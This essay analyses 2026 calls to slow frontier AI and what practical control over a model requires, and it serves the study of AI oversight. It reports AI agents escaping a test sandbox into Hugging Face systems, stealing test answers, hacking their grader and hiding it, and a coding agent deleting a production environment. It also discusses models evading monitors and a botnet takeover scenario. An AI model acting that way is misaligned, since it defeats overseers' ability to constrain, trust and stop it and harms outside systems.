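# De facto control over frontier AI models and the case for slower, staged development

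## Frontier AI development and the calls to slow it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few companies can afford to build one, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. During 2026, senior people at these companies began to argue publicly that the models' abilities were growing faster than their makers' control over them, and that development should slow down so that control could catch up. Control here means being able in practice to see what a model does, constrain it, stop it and undo its effects. Owning a model or having legal authority over it does not guarantee this ability. Some critics answer that a slowdown would only give less careful rivals the lead, while others say that control could fall behind even at the slower pace.

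### How developers make and use a model

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer takes a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers (the weights), and adjusts those numbers until the network is good at predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a huge body of text. The usual score for this is perplexity. Its logarithm, the log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, and lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures measured on code it had held back from training. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), the log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, as is customary,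 the (geometric) average probability for the right token rose from roughly 37% to 47%. Despite this modest-looking gain, the model at 0.76 was the one that began to solve open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been posing to its models.

A pretrained model continues text, and developers then use reinforcement learning to train it to do tasks, such as fixing a bug. A program or another model scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is largely how models learn to reason step by step in writing before they answer, and to work as agents that run for long stretches with tools such as a web browser or a command line. These gains do not show up in perplexity, as Qubit's *Az OpenAI közös felső határt szabna a mesterséges intelligencia fejlettségének* (2026) points out, so two models with the same perplexity can differ a good deal in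 what they can do.

Developers use frontier models internally well before the public sees them. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with a model named Claude Mythos Preview, compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high (*When AI builds itself*, 2026). Anthropic did not reveal until 7 April that the model, still unreleased, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

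In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared developers' written safety policies and found that they typically schedule evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. The policies also set conditions under which a developer would halt development. Developers often release a model by keeping its weights on computers they control and letting customers use it over the internet, perhaps with some functions open only to selected customers. They can also publish the weights, but they cannot take them back afterward.

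These steps overlap, and a model can affect the outside world before the last of them. It may already be running code during reinforcement learning and testing, when only the developer's own barriers separate it from the internet. Those barriers failed at OpenAI in July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how two of the company's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. One of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release, so a safety rule that applied only at release would not have covered it. This is presumably why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier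 model or use one internally, a proposal that Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises.

### Alignment, monitoring, evaluations and self-improvement

Alignment is the degree to which a model tries to do what its developers and users would, on reflection, want. One reason it can fail is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a high score, may produce a model that pursues the score in ways nobody wanted. Such faults may stay hidden until the model has more autonomy or ability. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

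People, or other models working for them, monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out, checking its actions and, as far as current methods allow, inspecting its internal states. A model's monitorability is how far these checks reveal its intentions, and it can change. In OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

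Capability evaluations measure what a model can do when testers try to draw out its best performance. In one well-known series, METR measures how long a task can be, in the working time of a skilled human, before the model fails half the time. Anthropic gives figures of about four minutes for its best model of March 2024, an hour and a half for its best model a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. METR could estimate only "at least" 16 hours for Mythos Preview because few of its tasks were longer. Such evaluations can show that a model is able to do something, but they are much weaker evidence that it is unable to, especially for the most capable models, whose abilities can exceed what the test measures.

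Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. The phrase causes some confusion because it also has a narrower use. In June 2026 Anthropic reserved it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and added that "we are not there yet". By September Amodei was writing that recursive self-improvement had started to happen across the industry. These statements can both be true because Amodei meant the growing share. His later essay calls the end point "full" recursive self-improvement. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic concedes that lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and people there still choose most of the problems.

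### Pause, pacing and staged development

News reports use "pause" and "slowdown" almost interchangeably, but the proposals differ in what would actually happen at a company.

A pause is a complete stop to a defined activity, for a limited or open-ended time. For example, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to do safety and security work.

Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping development. Anthropic has introduced a small version, which La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports: after training a new model, the company waits 14 days before using it for capabilities research on the next one. Work goes on in the meantime, only without help from the newest model. (The line is not perfectly sharp. Put off a single training run by some weeks and one has paused that run while pacing the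 company.)

In staged development, each step begins only after the developer has met stated safety conditions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a scheme on 22 November. Developers would agree on a first limit to capability, set partly by perplexity, and commit not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Work would resume when there was evidence that they had reached it, whereas a six-month pause or a 14-day wait ends after a fixed time. A staged scheme could therefore be far milder than a pause if developers reach the milestone quickly, or far harsher if they never do.

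### The calls to slow down, 2023 to 2026

The first call to reach a wide public came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter demanding an immediate pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. ITPro's *Tech pioneers call for six-month pause of "out-of-control" AI development* counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The leading laboratories did not pause. Amodei still thinks the idea "made little sense back then", because models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them during a pause. In October 2025 the institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. That call had over 50,000 signatories when the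 Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered it.

Most of the pressure to slow down had come from outside the companies until 4 June 2026, when Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. The company said it expected to do so itself if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement by employees of the frontier companies, was published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of capabilities accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They argue that society may therefore need the option to gain time, but that competition discourages any company or country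 from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing everyone together do not yet exist. They ask the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately or say how much slower development should eventually be. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Some signatories went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", and John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, without waiting for the US government.

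The statement stood out for the seniority of its signatories. They included Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Chris Olah; OpenAI's Pachocki and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division; and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. On the first day, the list held 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. It held 1,324 by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it in early August. People chose whether to sign, so the list does not measure opinion across the industry. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the statement's wording.

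In September the leaders began to discuss the present pace of development as well as future options. Pachocki wrote in "An Alien Mind" on 6 September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Two days later the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, answered for the administration that "We can't pause" because China would not. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, took its title from the employees' phrase. It called for outside evaluators inside every frontier company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic immediately committed to having outside evaluators. Altman agreed within hours, and Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the direction of the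 proposals. On 29 September several of the companies signed a non-binding accord at the White House to police themselves.

A second round of calls to slow AI development came on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked instead for legislation to slow it. He proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successor, and government power to block training or release. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Altman and Brockman's essay, published hours later, asked for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people and for proof of sufficient safeguards before each new capability threshold. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone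 limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes that OpenAI's plan relies on an agreement among laboratories, while Amodei's relies on the law.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow. The companies' own conduct lends some support to this suspicion. In September, the New York legislator Alex Bores had pointed out that OpenAI was working against mandatory third-party audits in several states. At the start of December there was still no new law, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’: Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for reining in advanced AI* says the Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely, while Qubit sees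 no chance of federal regulation under President Trump.

Axios had also reported, in late November, that many people who work at OpenAI and Anthropic think the strongest models inside their companies are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones altogether. A model withheld from the public can still run inside the company, writing code and helping to build the next model. Almost everyone who called for a slowdown in 2026 wanted time to get such systems under control, but few of them explained what developers would have to be able to do to count as controlling their models.

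## What de facto control over a model means

The phrase "de facto control" has no settled definition for AI models. "De facto" describes what holds in practice and "de jure" what holds in law, and the distinction matters when the two differ, as they do in a military occupation. If an army seizes a province and runs it, the state that lost the province remains the sovereign. A minister in exile may keep every legal right to give orders to the province's police, but the police will not carry them out. International law still treats the invader as the occupying power, with duties towards the inhabitants, because it has what lawyers call effective control.

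Writers on AI use "de facto" and "control" loosely. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress applies "de facto" to a government framework for frontier models that it considers voluntary in name only. Most of the research literature speaks of "loss of control" instead. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reviewed that literature in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* and found that even authors who discuss the loss at length rarely establish what control is. One definition they cite describes human oversight that fails to "adequately constrain" an autonomous AI, but a developer can't use it to judge whether its current oversight is adequate.

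They define control very broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this standard, a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook is not in control, because he stays hungry. This definition suits questions about humanity as a whole, but it is less useful to a developer deciding whether to let a particular model keep running. For example, people might keep their food supply secure without directly controlling any AI, or lose control of their courts to a flood of AI-generated fake evidence even though no AI had gained control of anything. Their account of how control works, which they take from engineering, does apply to the developer's decision. Control needs a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. If any of these steps fails, the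 room gets too hot or too cold.

### A working definition

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, a preprint on who could stop a frontier laboratory, come closest to a definition that works for a single model. They use only the word "control", but they plainly mean practical control, since they don't count being able to warn, audit or recommend a stop. They define control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and prevent, interrupt or constrain what happens next, early enough to change the outcome. Those who hold this capacity must also answer for failing to act when they should have. This is much the same loop that Chin and colleagues describe, with particular people in charge of it.

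De facto control over a frontier model is the practical ability to detect what the model does, constrain it, stop it and reverse its effects while that still matters. Detection requires both logs and a person or another program that recognises serious problems in them. Constraining the model means limiting what it can reach, such as which files it can open and whether it can use the internet. To stop the model, a developer must be able to halt every running copy, including any that an agent has started itself. To reverse its effects, the developer must find out what those copies changed and undo the changes.

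People often cannot reverse the effects of a decision, as when a document leaks. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that in such cases people have control only if they can prevent or constrain the decision before the point of no return. So the less a developer can undo, the earlier it must be able to intervene, and for some uses of a model, the only worthwhile control is being able to decide not to start.

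Accountability fits the definition less well, because an engineer who can stop a model has that ability even if they would face no consequences for letting it run. Rosenbacke and colleagues include accountability because it gives the person who can stop a model a reason to do so. It seems clearer to treat it as something that makes people more likely to exercise control, rather than as part of control itself.

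They are more convincing when they insist on practice. They call a power to stop that nobody has ever used or tested "a claim, not a fact". A company that has never shut down a large group of agents under realistic conditions may have a good plan for doing so, but it cannot yet know whether it is able to.

### Technical and institutional control

Rosenbacke and colleagues split control into a technical and an institutional part. Technical control means that someone is able to monitor, constrain or stop the system. Institutional control means that particular people are in a position to decide when that should happen. They need information about the problem, authority to act on it, independence from those who would rather carry on, and enough time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could lead to catastrophe, adds competence to this list. A reviewer who approves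 forty requests an hour without understanding them has only formal authority over them.

Institutional control is ineffective without technical control. A board can vote to shut down a model, but the vote has no effect if the model is running on computers the company cannot access. The board also won't hold that vote if nobody has noticed the model's worrying behaviour.

Technical means can be just as useless without institutional control. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them, and had expressed concerns about the bank for years. It never used its strongest power, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. The example is imperfect, because FINMA said afterwards that its toolkit also needed strengthening. On a Toyota assembly line, by contrast, any worker can pull a cord that stops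 the factory, and nobody may punish them for it, so the people who are likely to see a fault first have the authority to stop production.

*Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on the design of AI systems, has a compact rule for how these things should match:

ability to control ≥ authority to control ≥ responsibility

A safety officer who may halt a training run but has no access to it has more authority than ability. An engineer whom the company would blame for an accident but does not allow to intervene has more responsibility than authority. Both cases break the rule. But a company can follow the rule on paper and still fail to stop a run in time, if the only person with both the authority and the means is asleep and an engineer who could stop it is not allowed to. Rosenbacke and colleagues are therefore right to list time separately.

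*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems get around human oversight or work against it, from passive loss, in which people delegate important decisions to AI because of competitive pressure or because they have come to trust it. In passive loss, people can gradually stop using technical safeguards that are all still in place. Rosenbacke and colleagues think control is generally lost this way, with organisations giving it away "one delegation at a time" rather than AI taking it.

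That is too strong. They themselves describe how agents at OpenAI bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, although no human directed the individual steps. The decision to run those agents did not include permission to do these things. Even a company with an impeccable chain of command would have needed effective barriers to prevent them.

### Alignment, ownership and influence

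Some researchers use "control" for what others call alignment. Chin and colleagues note that the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the problem of control as the difficulty of getting highly capable systems to act reliably as humans intend. Roman Yampolskiy, another computer scientist, distinguishes types of control that depend on the model to very different extents. Under explicit control, the system follows direct orders. Under a looser type, it works out what people probably meant by their orders. Under delegated control, it acts on its own, doing what it believes people would approve of. The more people delegate in this way, the more they rely on the model's alignment.

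A model can be aligned without anyone controlling it. For example, it might do exactly what its developers would want on reflection, but run on so many machines that nobody could shut it down. That may go well, but if the developers were wrong about its alignment, they would have no way to recover. Conversely, a model that would do harm if it could may be under control because it is sealed in an isolated computer with a competent person watching. De facto control is therefore mostly valuable as insurance against being wrong about alignment.

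The two are connected, though. Anthropic's published rules for its models forbid them to resist being shut down, as does a draft code of conduct that Microsoft's AI division published in September 2026. A model that follows such a rule is easier to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues approve of the rule but point out that somebody must still have the means to stop the model and decide to use it. A stop that works only if the model cooperates also depends on alignment, so it could fail when the model is misaligned, which is when people would most need it.

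Owning a model, or possessing its weights, does not amount to control either. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from MIRI, a research institute that campaigns for a halt to the AI race, describes the case of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims so long as they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted a series of antisemitic remarks. Musk described changing the system prompt (the instructions a model receives ahead of a user's message) without success, and complained that the problem lay in the underlying model. This is good evidence that a developer can fail to steer its own model. It is weaker evidence for a general lack of control, because xAI ran Grok as an online service and could have taken it down, even though it could constrain the model's behavior only crudely.

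Influence is weaker than control because it works through somebody else's decision. An outside evaluator who publishes a warning may well change what a company does, but the company can ignore the warning. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that AI systems can have influence too, since a system without the authority to do something may still sway the person who has it. A reviewer who approves a model's work based on the model's own summary has lost much of the control over that decision, despite still having the authority to make it.

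### Meaningful human control

The nearest established concept is "meaningful human control", from the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments wanted such weapons to remain under meaningful human control, but they lacked a detailed theory of what this meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions for it.

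Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call one of their conditions for meaningful human control "tracking". The system must respond to the moral reasons that its designers or deployers would consider relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. It must do so reliably, including in situations that could have arisen but didn't. A weapon, for example, would have to detect whether there were children at a target and behave accordingly. They illustrate a failure of tracking with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It sorted new photographs correctly, but it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

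The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. This person must also be able to see that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. Their responsibility can trace back to a much earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to react properly when the accident happens, but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink.

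Meaningful human control and de facto control both require more than a human "in the loop". Someone who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. However, meaningful human control is mainly about responsibility, whereas de facto control is about whether anyone can still step in. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a suggestion that an autonomous weapon could remain under sufficient control with no human operator involved in the attack, provided commanders had followed a proper targeting procedure beforehand. Someone would then be responsible for the attack even if nobody could call it off.

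A model can also be under de facto control without being under meaningful control. A model that is insensitive to moral reasons fails the tracking condition, but it is under de facto control if it sits behind solid barriers, with a tested off switch and an attentive person in charge. Today's frontier models may also fail the tracing condition. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), their makers do not know exactly how the models think, or what they can do when they work autonomously with other agents. It is therefore not obvious that anyone "understands or is in the position to understand" such a system, even where the off switch works. Neither kind of control guarantees good results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people could have meaningful control over a system and use it for bad ends, and the same is true of de facto control.

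### Control by companies or by governments

In a second sense, de facto control over AI means that companies, rather than governments, decide in practice which models to build and who may use them. American law leaves a good deal of room for this. Just Security, a law and policy site, points out that California and New York are the only US jurisdictions with enforceable obligations for frontier developers, and that their laws require disclosure but don't let regulators halt a deployment. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes laboratories setting the terms of access to their models ad hoc while governments try to recover some oversight.

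Governments can still take such decisions away from a company very quickly. In June 2026, Amazon raised concerns with US officials about a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's restrictions) that could expose the cybersecurity capabilities of Anthropic's model Fable. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and another model, Mythos. The government also imposed export controls that eventually led Anthropic to take both models offline entirely. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on the limits of national AI capability, cites legal commentators who considered this the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model, rather than chips or weights. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models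 that might disappear overnight.

In this episode Amazon had influence, the US government made the decision, and Anthropic had the ability to carry it out. If the weights had been public, the same order would have achieved very little. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that "whoever produces the frontier controls the frontier". That is plausible if control means deciding who gets access, though the producer still needs the government's permission. But a producer may decide who gets access and still be unable to tell what its model is doing. The case for slower development rests mostly on this inability, which remains if a government makes the decision instead of a company.

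### Four test cases

A developer that publishes a model's weights may keep the copyright and attach a licence that forbids certain uses, so its de jure control is largely intact. But thousands of people may then run copies on their own machines. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the developer often cannot monitor what they do, and that malicious users can remove the safeguards, frequently with very little computing power. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, studied how people outside the companies could detect AI systems operating beyond human control, partly by interviewing 14 experts. They found that outsiders see fewer traces as a model moves from the cloud to local machines.

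Releasing copies of a model badly weakens detection and constraint, and it ends the developer's ability to stop the model, since no developer can recall every copy. Each user can still delete their own copy, which gives them control over that copy but not over the others.

Suppose instead that someone steals the weights. The developer's monitoring and off switches still work on the original, but not on the stolen copy. The developer keeps the legal right to control the copy, so this is a very clear case of de jure control without de facto control. It may not detect that the copy exists, let alone know what it is doing. Even if it found out, it would have no means to constrain or stop the copy.

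Cloud companies might be able to help find AI systems that nobody controls. Bollinger and colleagues argue that the reasoning of frontier-level agents has to pass through a small number of cloud providers, so those providers' network traffic is the most reliable place to look. But these providers are not the organisations that currently monitor for AI safety risks, and someone who stole a model and had a large data centre would not need to rent from them. Unless the thief had their own monitoring and barriers, they would have a powerful model that nobody controlled.

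An institutional failure can occur even when engineers can monitor a model well and shut it down in seconds. Suppose that on a Saturday night, a monitor reports that an agent is sending files out of the company's network. The engineer on duty understands the problem and could halt the agent, but company rules let only an executive stop such an expensive run, and she is on a plane. By the time she lands, the files are gone. Detection worked and the off switch would have worked, so the missing condition is authority that someone could use in time. This is probably the easiest of these failures to repair, because the company could quickly change the rule, and proposals for a named decision-maker and an outside supervisor address it. It is also easy to overlook, because anyone who inspected the system would find a working off switch.

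The hardest case may be a model that follows instructions and stops when told to. Its developer might ask it to improve the software used to train the next model, and overnight it could produce changes that would take a skilled team three months to check. If the developer uses those changes the next morning, people still have the authority and the means to stop the process, but they do not know whether they should. All of the work is available to read, but they have not had time to detect any problems in it.

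A model's obedience gives limited reassurance, because the model can carry out an instruction in a way nobody expected. Bollinger and colleagues describe a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, was given a routine bug to fix. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the production environment as the most efficient solution, and the service was down for 13 hours. The researchers also found that as agents prove useful, people tend to review their output less critically, lose track of what they have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate.

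Other models could do some of the checking much faster than people. The developer would then have to know how far it could trust those models, which is a smaller problem only if they are simpler or better understood than the model they check. Without such help, the developer has to hold the work back until people have checked it. Rosenbacke and colleagues take the strict view that letting a system act faster than humans can respond is itself a decision to give up control, and that companies should make it as carefully as a decision they can never undo. They also want developers to publish how long each new model took to build and how long it took to check.

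### Control as a matter of degree

Most real situations lie between full control and none. Chin and colleagues argue that one should always ask who is in control, and at what level. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, the company lost control over what they could reach, but it could still shut them down. Hugging Face, whose systems the agents had entered, could only defend itself.

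Losses of control also differ in size. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into three degrees by severity (how many people a loss affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). It scores both from 0 to 100, using economic impact as a proxy, and calls the scales arbitrary. They are useful for putting scenarios in a rough order, but the exact numbers mean little.

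Because control works as a loop, strength at one point does not make up for weakness at another. Suppose that a developer's monitors catch 90% of serious problems early enough, that someone with authority responds promptly to 80% of those, and that the attempt to stop the model then succeeds 95% of the time. The developer contains

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 68%

of serious problems. Better monitors that catch 99% would raise this only to about 75%. Leaving the monitors alone and getting the prompt responses up to 95% would raise it to about 81%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a developer could spend heavily on monitoring research and gain less than it would from a better rota for its duty officers.

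The calculation probably overstates the developer's control, because it treats the percentages as fixed. A model that could recognise the monitor might misbehave only in ways the monitor couldn't detect, so a 90% detection rate in tests would be weak evidence that the monitor would catch the problems that mattered. Chin and colleagues make a related point using the term "requisite variety" from cybernetics, which means that a controller needs enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbances come up. A more capable model can cause more kinds of disturbance, so the same safeguards give a developer less control over it than over its predecessor.

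Ball observes that developers make small updates to a model's weights almost weekly, which is why he would rather regulate the company than the model. These updates also make a successful shutdown test in March imperfect evidence about the version customers are using in June.

Ball doubts that anyone should expect complete control. He argues that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them, and that the systems are so complex that people will probably never solve these problems perfectly and will have to get by with piecemeal solutions. He therefore wants governance to aim for "a modicum of order" instead of absolute control, mainly through incentives. Under his proposal, private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers who volunteered, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' use of their models.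 He adds that one can argue against any group having absolute control over the development of something so powerful.

Ball is writing about AI development across many firms, so his conclusion does not apply directly to a single model. The industry as a whole could be doing reasonably well while one laboratory was running a model it could not stop. Muddling through also depends on people being able to recover from their mistakes and learn from them, which is a reasonable assumption when a chatbot invents a discount but not when a model's worst effects would be irreversible.

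He is surely right about perfection, though. Requiring developers to prove perfect control before each advance would amount to a permanent ban on advances. A usable requirement has to state how much control is enough: which problems a developer must be able to detect, how quickly it must be able to stop the model, and how often it may fail. The standard should be far stricter for a model that can break into other companies' computers than for one that can only write text for people to read.

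## The argument that slower development gives time to establish control

People who want to slow AI development generally believe that developers could gain adequate control over more capable models if they had longer to work on it. Written out, their argument has five premises:

1. Control has to be built by work that takes time.
2. Today's models are good enough to learn from.
3. At the present rate, dangerous capability will arrive before that work is done.
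4. Slowing capability does not slow the control work as much.
5. Developers will use the time they gain for control work.

If all five premises are true, slower development means more of the control work will be done when dangerous capability arrives, though a slowdown may be too short to finish it. The argument also doesn't account for the harm caused by delay, so somebody could accept every premise and still prefer to go fast. Amodei knows this harm well, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he still wants to slow down.

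### The reasons Amodei and Pachocki give

Amodei recalls that people who proposed a pause in 2023 could not say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Two developments in 2026 changed Amodei's mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents also tried to hack the system that graded them, and some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The economic damage was minimal, but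 Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, if developers spent it on alignment, would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he would use the time for: alignment, interpretability (the science of how models work internally), more testing and evaluation, and "operational excellence", which presumably includes preventing agents from accidentally getting out of test environments. He also wants to give the public time to debate how society should use the technology.

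Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) starts from a more technical problem, generalisation. A developer can train a model in only some of the situations it will meet, and has to rely on it to apply what it learned to the rest. The smarter models get, the less their work resembles their training, and the harder it is to be sure how they will act.

He describes two main ways of training for alignment, each with a known weakness. In the first, the developer scores the model's behaviour against written principles during reinforcement learning. This can work very well in the average case, but it depends on which situations the training covered. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, never tried to trick people into helping them, but they crossed other boundaries, against the spirit of values that OpenAI had taught them in different settings. In the second, the developer writes or selects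 training text so that the model learns a well-behaved character from it. If the developer then trains that model hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn to distort its aligned-seeming thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal.

No satisfactory theory predicts which lessons a model will generalise, so developers have to check by observation. OpenAI relies mainly on reading the model's written reasoning, a method that Pachocki says is becoming less reliable. He concludes that developers should increase the computing power used to train models only as far as their confidence in safety allows. He wants the safety policies that companies now write for themselves to become widely mandated conditions for continued development, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will be common until then.

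The two arguments lead to different kinds of slowdown. Amodei's depends on a year or two being roughly enough. Pachocki's doesn't depend on an estimate of time, but somebody must judge when confidence is high enough for the next round of scaling, and that round would never happen if confidence stayed too low.

### How long the control work takes

Few people would deny that establishing control takes work and time. Estimates of how much time range from one or two years to three decades.

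Institutions are slow for reasons that have little to do with AI research. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. In four years, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who signed the employees' statement in July, wants an ecosystem of independent auditors with plenty of practice at overseeing AI companies, according to his wish list in thezvi's blog post *The Pacing of the Frontier*. More money could speed up hiring, but the auditors would still need years to gain that experience.

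Amodei's view of 2023 therefore seems a little too dismissive. Alignment researchers may have had little to learn from the models of that time, but legislators could still have written reporting rules and auditors could have started practising.

*Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a 2025 post, treats it as a crucial open question whether alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research. Each step in such research has to wait for the one before, so adding researchers would not finish it sooner. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, even with help from AI (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

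Some of this disagreement is about the goal. In September, Amodei claimed that extra time would greatly reduce the risk. In November, he wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". If two extra years cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 5%, to use invented numbers, that would be a great reduction, but the risk would still be far from very small. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the November claim more than he argues for it, and finds no explanation of why he believes Anthropic can build such systems safely. The complaint is fair, and the weaker claim, that a year or two of work would help a good deal, is much easier to believe.

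### What today's models can teach

The Hugging Face agents are good evidence that current models are worth studying, since researchers could not have learned the same things from any 2023 model. The agents kept one boundary and broke others, so researchers can now ask how the training for that boundary differed, change the training for the others and test again.

But someone could equally say that today's models will look like bacteria next to those of 2028. If the next model is always the better one to study, there is never a right time to slow down. This problem goes away if the decision depends on whether existing models already show the kinds of failure that researchers need to understand. Amodei's list for 2023 was deception, manipulation, cheating and cyberattacks, and present models can do all of these. It is much less certain whether they also show the worst failures of later models.

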